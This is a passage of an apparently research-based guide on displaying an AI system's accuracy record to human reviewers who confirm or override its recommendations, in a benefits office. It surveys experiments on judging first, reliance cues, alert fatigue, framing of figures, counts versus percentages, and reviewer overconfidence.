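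Among professionals with a stronger AI, the order made little difference overall. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point gap between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher than those who gave their own first, by 8.9 points.

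The trial also exposed a problem with including the doctor's answers in the AI's input, as happened when doctors went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI went first. If an office asks reviewers to judge first, it should keep their judgement out of the AI's input. Otherwise the AI may move towards the reviewer's judgement, and a record based on its independent recommendations would no longer describe its performance.

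Even if judging first doesn't improve the final decision, it also gives the office a cleaner count of real disagreements, which it needs to measure disagreement accuracy. But it takes time, because the reviewer has to reach a decision on every claim without help. An office could ask for a first judgement on a random sample of claims and let reviewers see the recommendation straight away on the rest.

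### Prompts that depend on the reviewer's behaviour

A display can also stay hidden until someone seems to be relying on the AI too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada tested this in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), using a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or looked at the image themselves.

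The drone's automatic inspection was 90% reliable at first, but its reliability dropped to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. People inspecting the images themselves were right about 86% of the time. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

One group had only this indicator. The other groups also received a cue if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea".

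People with only the indicator inspected manually at 15% of checkpoints in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant increase. Among those who saw the worded cue, manual inspection rose from 17% to 63%. They also became significantly better than the first group at telling roads with potholes from those without. Their accuracy in the storm was 72%, compared with 60% for the first group, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

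These results count against simply leaving an accuracy figure on the screen, since people may stop noticing it or fail to connect it with the choice they are making. But the evidence is mixed. The pilots described earlier did better with a continually updated display, and Cabrera and colleagues' warnings, which appeared beside the AI's answer, helped on some items. Okamura and Yamada also showed every participant the indicator, so they could not measure its effect separately. Their most effective cue gave advice about a choice rather than an accuracy figure, and their analysis left out 78 of the 194 participants, who steered off course and did not finish in time.

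Knowing when to show such a cue is harder in a benefits office. Okamura and Yamada controlled the drone's reliability and could safely assume that people would do better in the storm. The office knows only the average accuracy of its AI and its reviewers on a case type, so it can't tell whether accepting a particular recommendation is a mistake. It could still notice a pattern, such as a reviewer who has accepted the AI's recommendation on 60 contested resignations in a row when the AI is wrong on 28% of such cases.

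In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada report a similar experiment with 70 people in which a simple cue reduced under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes a system that predicts how seeing the AI's confidence would affect a person's decision to rely on the AI, and shows the confidence only when it seems likely to affect that decision. The system could often leave the confidence out with little effect on the quality of people's decisions, whereas leaving it out at random did more harm. Showing it less often is useful because constantly watching such information can add to people's workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out.

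### A working example from breast screening

A rare, well-targeted prompt can be useful, as German breast screening shows. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a system with a "safety net" feature. If a radiologist judges a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, the system shows an alert and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the suggestion.

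Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times, in fewer than 1% of examinations. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, leading to 204 breast cancer diagnoses. The radiologists were about as willing to reconsider as Goodwin's students were when advised to change a forecast, and much more willing than the students who saw the warning. The alert showed radiologists where to look, which neither the warning nor a track record can do.

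About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. The real share of correct alerts may be higher, because some alerts that radiologists rejected may also have been right. Radiologists who saw "9%" on the screen might have ignored the alert, even though following it would be worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than ten times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up.

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the group without AI, and recalled no more women for further tests. But they chose when to use the system, which also labelled many mammograms as normal, so the higher detection rate cannot all be attributed to the alert.

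### What happens when prompts become routine

Hospitals have long used software that warns doctors at the moment they prescribe a drug that may interact dangerously with another. Doctors can dismiss the warning, which medical researchers call overriding the alert. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians dismiss 79.8% of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

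A high dismissal rate may be due to poor warnings rather than careless people. In the same review, the share of dismissals that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The reasons clinicians recorded did little to explain the dismissals, since one of the most common was "Will monitor". Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

People often blame ignored warnings on alert fatigue, in which frequent or irrelevant warnings lead people to stop paying proper attention to any of them. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that set out how to measure alert fatigue. The paper recommends looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established starting level. By that standard, a benefits office would need to know whether reviewers are withdrawing fewer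 bad overrides than they did when the display was new. It couldn't diagnose fatigue from the share of reviewers who press "confirm".

How often the figure appears seems to matter. Pharmaceutical Press reports that repeated alerts are more likely to be ignored than first-time ones, and that prescribers dismissed up to 74% of alerts about serious reactions that had a strong clinical basis. A reviewer who specialises in contested resignations could see the same accuracy figure several times a day. After a week they will know it by heart and click past the screen without reading it. The office might therefore shorten the prompt for experienced reviewers and show it in full again when the figure changes.

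People may keep heeding warnings for longer when the warnings are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about a common class of painkillers, triggered by genes that affect how a patient's body breaks down these drugs. Prescribers accepted 63% of the warnings, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted about 96% when the patient had no earlier prescription for this type of drug, but only 40% when the patient had one. Many may have dismissed the warning because they knew the patient had taken the drug before. Similarly, a reviewer may have a good reason to override an AI with a strong record.

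### The objection to prompting only on disagreement

A prompt that appears only when a reviewer tries to override the AI makes disagreeing harder than agreeing. A tired reviewer with twenty claims left can avoid the extra screen by accepting the recommendation. The prompt also never appears when a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, so it can't directly raise the error catch rate.

This objection is strongest where officials rarely disagree with the system. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, and a second person has to approve any change they make to its estimate. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend, and the system does not show users this figure. If the figure appeared only on disagreement, officials would see it in about 3%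 of cases, and those about to accept a "high risk" rating, who most need it, would not see it.

Legal liability can make it even riskier to disagree with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one invented case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

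Learning the AI's error rates made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient. The share fell to a third among those who also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein says people have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it makes mistakes.

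Judging first may also offer reviewers some legal protection. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered a radiologist who had wrongly rejected the AI's finding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if radiologists disagree with AI and are wrong, it will be used against them.

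A track-record display could affect blame in two ways. It would record that the reviewer saw "90%" and overrode the AI anyway, which would look bad if the override turned out to be wrong. But it would also record that the AI was known to be wrong one time in ten, and that kind of information made the mock jurors more lenient. Benefits officials seldom face a jury, but their managers also judge mistakes with hindsight. An office that wants reviewers to use their judgement should make clear that it won't punish a well-reasoned override just because it proves wrong.

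### Prompting on acceptance too

One reply to the objection is to prompt reviewers when they accept a recommendation as well, but only on case types where the AI's record is weak. With the earlier split of 750 layoffs and 250 contested resignations, suppose the 150 overrides divide like this:

| | Layoffs | Contested resignations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 70 |
| Overrides | 60 | 90 |
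| Overrides that correct an error | 20 | 40 |
| Recommendations accepted | 690 | 160 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 30 |

Prompting reviewers when they accept a recommendation on a resignation claim would add 160 prompts per 1,000 claims and cover 30 of the 40 errors they now miss. Covering the other ten would take 690 more prompts, on layoff claims. If the figure appeared only on accepted resignation claims and the 150 overrides, reviewers would see it 310 times per 1,000 claims, less than a third as often as if it appeared beside every recommendation.

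This prompt should show the AI's accuracy on the recommendations reviewers accept, which is 81% (130 of 160), rather than its 72% accuracy on all contested resignations. The accepted recommendations are more accurate because reviewers have already corrected some of the AI's mistakes. The office can estimate this figure from the same blind re-review that provides disagreement accuracy.

Because most accepted recommendations are right, reviewers should respond by checking the claim again rather than reversing their decision. The prompt raises the number of right decisions only if reviewers reverse wrong acceptances at more than 4.3 times (130/30) the rate for right ones. If reviewers reverse nine of the 30 wrong acceptances and five of the 130 right ones after checking again, the office gains four right decisions.

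Goodwin and colleagues' experiment includes a small test of this idea. In promotion months, students who left the forecast alone saw advice to reconsider. They then changed it in 41 of 85 cases, and 61% of those changes improved accuracy. That rate was lower than the 80% for changes students in the same group made without prompting, but far higher than the rate for changes they insisted on after a warning.

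The advice also gave a specific reason: the program could not take the promotion into account. A prompt on contested resignations could likewise point out that the AI had only the file and ask whether anyone has called the former supervisor.

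## Wording the figure

An office can describe an AI's record as "right on 46 of the last 50 claims", "92% correct" or "8% wrong", and people may respond differently to each. The evidence on wording comes mostly from studies of students and online volunteers and from research on explaining medical risks to patients, and none of it comes from officials about to override an AI.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

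In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to imagine they were clinicians looking for an invented disease. The students classified tissue images by whether they had more dark or light cells, so they could see the right answer without help. A simulated AI labelled 60 images, 50 of them correctly. All ten mistakes were on images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

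Before the students started, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. A third group read nothing about the AI's accuracy. Afterwards, all the students classified additional images without the AI.

| What students read | Errors on images the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind of image later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
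| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The averages fall in the order the researchers expected, but they don't show that "20% wrong" protects people better than "80% correct", because the difference between those two groups was far from significant. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the students who read no figure, but only in the second half of the images they classified with the AI. The overall difference between the three groups was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for which of two versions of the colour rule each student had used.

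Reading about the AI's errors did not make students worse at classifying the images it got right. Every group misclassified 5% to 7% of the hardest of those images. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for benefits reviewers. Students could check a label by comparing two colours, whereas a reviewer has to weigh conflicting letters, and extra doubt could easily lead them to override more correct refusals.

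A warning without any number may work about as well. In a second experiment, 198 people used a similar AI, and half first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read this warning made errors on 17% of the images the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for the others, a significant difference. But in a third experiment, people who read a warning and then used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

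Vicente and Matute describe conflicting results from earlier studies of the two framings. Lacson and colleagues found that people used a diagnostic aid differently when it was described as "80% correct" rather than "20% incorrect". Kim and Song found that either figure made people less likely to accept an AI's advice than no figure, with no difference between the two. The evidence that framing matters is stronger in medicine. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on presenting health probabilities to the public and found moderate to strong evidence that describing an outcome as a gain or a loss changes both how likely it seems and what people do or intend to do.

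Reviewers would see the figure on an override screen after they had already rejected the AI's recommendation. Stressing the AI's mistakes might encourage them to go ahead, and stressing its successes might encourage them to back down, whether or not the override is sound. On a yes-or-no claim, either the AI or the reviewer must be right, so the wording can avoid favoring either by giving the number of such disagreements in which each was right.

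### How large a percentage seems

A reviewer may also give a percentage more or less weight than it deserves. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, people underweight large probabilities and overweight small ones. If people treat accuracy figures the same way, they will undervalue a highly accurate AI and overvalue an inaccurate one.

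The theory describes this with a probability weighting function, which converts a stated probability *p* into the weight *w* it carries in a decision:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and the distortion grows as γ falls further below 1. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, from people's choices between gambles. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, 0.9 to the power 0.61 is 0.938, and 0.1 to the power 0.61 is 0.245. Their sum is 1.183, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.318. Dividing 0.938 by 1.318 gives a weight of 0.71, so a displayed "90%" would count for about as much as 71% should.

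| Figure in the benefits example | Displayed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on layoffs | 96% | 82% |
| AI right on all claims | 90% | 71% |
| AI right on contested resignations | 72% | 55% |
| AI right in disagreements | 69% | 53% |
| Reviewer right in disagreements | 31% | 32% |

These weights are only illustrative, because choosing between gambles differs from deciding whether to trust an AI. Still, they suggest another reason to show both sides of the record. A reviewer who sees only "the AI is right in 69% of disagreements" might treat it as little better than a coin toss. If the screen also shows that reviewers were right in 31%, the reviewer compares a weight of 53 with a weight of 32, a ratio closer to the true odds.

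People seem to respond weakly to accuracy figures. In an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, people who saw no accuracy figure agreed with an AI in about 75% of their final decisions. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% didn't change how readily people switched to the AI's advice, and a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

But a figure that seems larger doesn't always have more influence. With the same γ, "80% correct" has a weight of 61%, which leaves 39% for errors, while "20% wrong" has a weight of only 26%. When Vicente and Matute asked students afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, their estimates differed in the same direction, averaging 35% in the "80% correct" group and 27% in the "20% wrong" group. The "80% correct" group should therefore have been warier of the AI, but if anything they followed more of its mistakes.

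A designer could try to correct for the distortion by changing the number shown. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) tested this with predictions about rain and loan approvals. They first calibrated a model so that events it rated 80% likely happened about 80% of the time, then ran its probabilities through an approximate inverse of the weighting function. For example, if people treat 90% as though it were 80%, the screen shows 90% for an event that is 80% likely.

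People's actions followed the adjusted predictions significantly more closely than the ones that were only calibrated, although they didn't report trusting the model more. Nizri and colleagues didn't measure whether people also made better decisions.

An office should not adjust a track record to correct for how reviewers weight percentages. With γ at 0.61, it would have to display about 91% for contested resignations to give the true 72% its proper weight. That would misstate how often the AI had been right, and a reviewer who asked for the underlying counts would find out. The adjustment would also be too large for anyone who already reads percentages correctly.

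### Explaining the figure with a comparison

If people underuse an accuracy figure because they don't grasp what it means, a familiar comparison might help. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 online participants, who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. For each application, they made a first decision, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

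One group saw only the advice. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. The third read the same figure with one of three comparisons: the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid, a five-day weather forecast, or the punctuality of French trains.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Advice only | 54% |
| Advice and "75% accurate" | 55% |
| Advice, "75% accurate" and a comparison | 48% |

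The comparisons did not lead people to rely on the AI more appropriately, and participants who saw them made significantly fewer correct decisions. The plain percentage did not help either. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who accepted all its advice would have scored 70%.

Participants' comments suggest how a comparison can go wrong. One participant thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and so distrusted the AI too. Another, given a comparison with French trains, had never taken one. Of the 102 people who saw a comparison, 57 commented on it negatively and 32 positively, and 14 of those 57 said the percentage was clear enough by itself. The researchers suspect that the real obstacle was people's overconfidence in their own decisions.

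In a follow-up, 248 other people each saw all three comparisons. They were far less familiar with French trains than with weather forecasts (averaging 1.7 and 5.1 on a six-point scale), but relied on the AI about equally with either comparison. The choice of comparison made little difference, but the study couldn't test whether having one helps, because everyone saw comparisons. Both studies used a single stated accuracy and comparisons from outside lending. A comparison with other reviewers might work differently, since they do the same job.

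### Counts or percentages

Many guides to risk communication recommend stating probabilities as counts. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, argues that people consistently find "X out of 100 people like you" easier to understand than a percentage. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that the choice makes little difference to how large a probability seems. People are about equally concerned by "1%" and "10 in 1,000".

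Part of the disagreement is about what "natural frequencies" means. Some writers use the term for any count out of 100. Ancker and colleagues reserve it for counts that come from one group of people and that readers can combine to work out another probability. Such counts help a great deal with that task. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of such problems when the information was given as probabilities and 45% when it was given as natural frequencies.

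The benefits example contains a problem of this kind. Reviewers have to work out who is usually right when they disagree with the AI, given its 90% accuracy and their own 80%. Few people could do that in their heads. Counts make it much easier: "Out of 1,000 claims, reviewers disagreed with the AI on 260. The AI was right on 180 of these and the reviewer on 80." But if the screen already shows disagreement accuracy, reviewers don't need to do the calculation, so counts help more in training material than on the screen.

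In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) ran the closest test with an AI. They asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin images showed cancer. The AI was right on 12 of the images, and participants' first answers were right 53% of the time. One group saw nothing about the AI's confidence, two saw its confidence as a percentage (calibrated for one group but not the other), and the last saw it as a count. The last group read, for example, that the AI would label 72 of 100 similar images harmless, and that 51 of those 72 would really be harmless.

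Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, those who saw counts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was more confident. In the other three groups, switching was unrelated to the AI's confidence. But counts did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, people who saw counts switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases, and those who saw no confidence information did so in 8 of 18. The rates in the four groups did not differ significantly.

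This is weak evidence for counts because each group had only about a dozen people. The percentage was also presented as "AI confidence", while the count described how the AI would perform on similar images, so people may have responded to that description rather than to the use of a count. If so, a track record should benefit whether the office writes it as a count or a percentage. Unlike a track record, which is the same for every case of a given type, the AI's confidence also varied from image to image.

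One kind of count to avoid is "1 in X". Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a probability seems larger in this format than as a percentage or a number out of 100, so "wrong 1 time in 10" may sound worse than "wrong 10 times in 100". In *From numerical to empathy*, the effect reversed for large probabilities, which people judged to be smaller in this format. The format also makes case types hard to compare. The AI's error rates of 4% on layoffs and 28% on contested resignations would become "1 in 25" and roughly "1 in 4", and the reader would have to notice that the smaller number means more errors.

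The reader has to know what the figure counts. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, advises against statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they omit the group that the 10% refers to. It recommends naming the group and the period, whether the figure is a percentage or a count. "The AI is 72% accurate" has the same fault, and "In 2026, the AI was right on 72% of contested resignations" corrects it by naming the type of case and the year.

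### Showing how few claims the office has checked

Unlike percentages, counts show the sample size. "92%" could mean 46 claims out of 50 or 460 out of 500. Adding a decimal can obscure this further, because "92.0%" looks more exact but is based on the same data. A single study in the review by Ancker and colleagues suggests that extra digits can also make a probability seem larger.

Reviewers may not draw the right conclusion from a count alone, though. Someone without statistical training has no reason to know that 46 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 81% to 97%. People also tend to notice the number correct and overlook the total (denominator neglect), so 46 correct claims out of 50 may seem a weaker record than 120 out of 150, although the second rate is only 80%.

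Research offers little guidance on what to add to the figure. Of the more than 460 findings in the review, 29 compare ways of showing uncertainty, and only one of those measures what people did or intended to do. An office could print the range, but some reviewers will take "81% to 97%" to mean that the AI's accuracy varies from day to day. The office could instead say in words what the sample is too small to show, such as whether the AI or the reviewer is usually right. That seems more useful to a reviewer who must confirm or withdraw an override, but it is a matter of judgement.

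Another possibility is an icon array, a grid of small symbols with one for each case. Fifty squares with four shaded would show both the AI's errors and the sample size. *Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends such grids because they reduce denominator neglect. The grid has to include the correct cases too, since Ancker and colleagues found that showing only the affected ones changes how large the probability seems. There is no good reason to animate the grid, given the finding in the same team's commentary, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

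In the earlier example, the AI was right on 36 of 50 claims, or 72%, but shrinkage raised the figure to 81%. Printing "36 of 50" beside "81%" would look like a mistake. The simplest solution for an office that uses shrinkage is to show reviewers raw counts, and only for case types with enough checked claims that shrinkage would hardly change the percentage.

### Two wordings for a contested resignation

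Suppose the AI recommends refusing a contested resignation and the reviewer wants to pay. The office has checked 120 randomly chosen past disagreements of exactly this kind. The reviewer was right on 66 and the AI on 54. (These are new invented numbers, because the earlier example didn't divide contested resignations by the AI's recommendation.) A poor screen would read:

> The AI is 90% accurate.
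>
> Are you sure you want to override it?

The first line gives the AI's accuracy on all claims, although it is right on only 72% of contested resignations and was right in only 45% of these disagreements. It names no group or period and mentions only the AI's successes. The second line implies that the reviewer is probably mistaken, which the record doesn't support. Here is a better version:

> You want to pay this claim, but the AI recommends refusing it. In 2026, independent checkers re-examined 120 contested resignations with the same disagreement, without seeing either answer. The reviewer was right on 66 and the AI on 54. This is too few claims to tell who is right more often. Which document, or which person you spoke to, supports paying this claim?

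| Line | Reason for the choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes clear which disagreement the record describes | Judgement |
| 2 | Names the group and period | Risk-communication guidance for patients |
| 2 | Says how the office found the right answers | Judgement |
| 3 | Gives both sides of the record | Evidence that framing matters in health; mixed evidence for AI accuracy |
| 3 | Uses counts instead of percentages | Judgement, since the two seem equally large to readers; counts also show the sample size |
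| 3 | Adds no comparison with forecasts or trains | One experiment, by He and colleagues |
| 4 | States the uncertainty in words | Judgement |
| 5 | Asks for a reason instead of giving a warning | Goodwin's experiments with forecasters |

The fourth line has to change with the record. With 120 checked disagreements, the AI's true share of right answers could be from about 36% to 54%, so either side might be right more often. If the office had checked 1,200 and found the same proportions, the range would be about 42% to 48%, and the line could read "Reviewers have been right slightly more often than the AI." The office should decide in advance when to switch between these sentences, so that nobody chooses the wording for each case type based on the answer they want reviewers to give.

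## Showing reviewers their own record beside the AI's

A reviewer who reads that the AI is right on 90% of claims still needs to estimate their own accuracy to decide whether to override it, and that estimate is often too high. The reviewer in the running example is right on 80% of claims, so if their errors are independent of the AI's, 31% of possible overrides would be right. A reviewer who wrongly believes they are right on 95% of claims would put that chance at 68%, and so would override the AI even if they fully believed its accuracy figure.

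People can also underestimate how well the AI performs, as participants did in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), and this makes overestimating their own skill more harmful. An office could try to correct both estimates by showing reviewers their own record next to the AI's.

### The people who knew most used the rule least

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a quiz on the rules of baseball, then asked them which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team's place in the standings. They also learned that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

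People who had done well on the quiz were more confident, used the rule less and got fewer answers right than people who had done badly. Officials with long experience may be similarly hard to persuade. But their experience is directly relevant to claims, whereas knowing the rules of baseball helps little in guessing who won an award.

In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) report that raising participants' motivation made them use the rule even less. They also describe an accurate equation for detecting a kind of heart disease, which emergency doctors applied to only 2.8% of patients once its use became voluntary. In a study by Whitecotton, financial analysts who were more confident beforehand relied less on a forecasting aid. None of this proves that overconfidence causes people to ignore good advice, so Sieck and Arkes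 tried to reduce overconfidence and see whether people then used the advice more.

### Three attempts to reduce overconfidence

Participants in all three experiments played new lawyers who had to predict whether possible jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. The "jurors" were real people who had answered an American survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and view of sex before marriage, then gave a prediction and a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right.

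Those with access to a statistical equation could press a button to see its prediction. The instructions said the equation was correct for 77% of the people whose data was used to build it, and warned that it might do slightly worse on new people. It was correct for 74% of new people.

In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60 as a test. In the test, students with access to the equation opened it for only 30% to 43% of jurors, depending on the group. They were right on 65% of jurors, compared with 61% or 62% for students without it. They would have been right on about 74% if they had always followed the equation, and on about 70% even if they had gone only by the juror's view of premarital sex.

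Sieck and Arkes then asked how often the students had been right when their choice differed from the equation's. The student's share and the equation's had to add up to 100%, so nobody could overlook that one side was wrong each time. They asked the same question in the later experiments:

| Choices that differed from the equation's | Participants thought they were right | They were right |
|---|---|---|
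| Experiment 1, no feedback | 61% | 24% |
| Experiment 1, right answers shown during practice | 49% | 25% |
| Experiment 2, four groups | 45–49% | 23–30% |
| Experiment 3, no calibration exercise | 61% | 25% |
| Experiment 3, calibration exercise | 54% | 20% |

Half of the students in the first experiment were given the right answer after each of the first 120 jurors. This feedback did not make them more accurate in the test or less confident as they judged each juror. It lowered their estimate afterwards from 61% to 49%, which was still about twice the true rate.

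Feedback may teach people more about an adviser than about themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) concludes that learning the right answers is crucial for people to adjust to how reliable a language model's advice is. An official who never hears how a claim turned out gets no such feedback on the AI's judgment or their own.

The second experiment, with 148 paid participants, came closer to showing reviewers a record of their own overrides. Everyone saw the right answers during practice. Some participants then saw graphs comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, including a separate graph for the cases where they had disagreed with the equation. The graphs had no detectable effect on confidence, accuracy or use of the equation. Sieck and Arkes suspect that people dismissed the practice jurors as unusually tricky or ignored the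 results.

A question worked slightly better than a graph. Every 40 cases, some participants had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they differed from the equation. In the test, they opened the equation for 39% to 48% of jurors, compared with 26% to 29% for the others. But they were no less overconfident, and their accuracy barely changed. They may simply have grown used to consulting the equation.

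### Making people work through their own results

In the third experiment, 75 students judged 60 jurors without the equation. About half then saw a graph of their average confidence and accuracy and had to enter both figures from memory. They also had to state whether they were overconfident and how much they should adjust. They could look at the graph again, but the program would not continue until every entry was correct. All the students then judged 60 more jurors with the equation available.

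| | No exercise | Calibration exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Choice matched the equation's | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 10 points | 6 points |

All four differences were statistically significant. This is the best evidence that correcting people's view of themselves can make them use good advice more. Just showing people a graph had not worked, so a small line reading "your accuracy: 80%" might also have little effect.

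The exercise didn't help students choose when to disagree with the equation. Students who did it disagreed on 13% of jurors, compared with 22% for those who didn't. Based on the averages in the first table, they were right in only about 20% of those disagreements, compared with 25% for the other group. They therefore corrected roughly three of the equation's mistakes per 100 jurors, while the other group corrected five or six. Their accuracy still rose because they made far fewer bad changes. In the terms used for benefits claims, both under-reliance and the error catch rate fell.

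These students often differed from the equation without looking at it, so many of their disagreements were not overrides. A benefits reviewer always sees the recommendation and has to reject it deliberately. That could make reviewers more careful, but it could also mean that only the most confident ones override it.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested the same idea with an AI. Their 117 online participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. About half first made 20 practice predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. Afterwards, they saw a summary comparing their confidence with their accuracy. Everyone then made predictions, saw advice from an AI that was 75% accurate, and revised their answers.

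The practice group rejected less of the AI's correct advice than the other group and finished with higher accuracy. But they accepted about as much of its wrong advice, and they were no better at reaching the right answer when they had initially disagreed with the AI. They were also more accurate before seeing any advice, averaging 78%. Unlike the other group, they had practiced on twenty cases with answers, which may have taught them the task as well as their own limits.

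Any improvement in self-knowledge might also fade once people start working with an AI. In one of the two studies in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence was less closely related to accuracy among people who asked for AI advice. The second study found no such effect from merely seeing the advice.

### When people see both scores

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) showed people their own score beside a model's. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. The workers gave an answer, saw the model's and could then revise their own. Some had read a stated accuracy of 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% for the model, and others had read no figure.

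After 20 predictions, every participant saw a screen with their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They then made 20 more predictions. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the screen, and about 1% afterwards. Paying a bonus for each right answer made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. When it had been right on only 55%, people told it was 90% accurate no longer relied on it significantly more than people told it was 60% accurate. When it had been right every time, the stated figure still affected reliance. A third experiment confirmed that observed accuracy affects reliance whether the stated accuracy is low or high. An office that displays too high a figure should therefore expect reviewers to discount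 it, provided they find out how claims turn out.

People may have compared the model with themselves. In the first experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model by the halfway point. Agreement with the model rose after the screen in all ten groups, including those who had read "90%" or "95%" and now saw 80%. If people had only compared the model's two figures, those groups should have relied on it less.

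Some people had beaten the model's stated accuracy but not its observed accuracy, for example by scoring 70% after reading that the model was 60% accurate. Those who had read "60%" switched to the model's answer 11 to 15 percentage points more often after seeing the screen. Yin and colleagues conclude that people probably compare their own score with the model's observed accuracy, and they suggest letting people try a task alone before giving them the model.

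That conclusion comes from an exploratory analysis and has an exception. When a model described as 90% accurate was right on only 55% of cases, people who had done even worse did not start following it more. Every participant also saw both scores, so the experiments can't separate the effect of seeing their own score from that of seeing the model's, or from practice. Twenty cases are also very few, and a model that gets 16 of them right could have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

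### A case where people were not to blame

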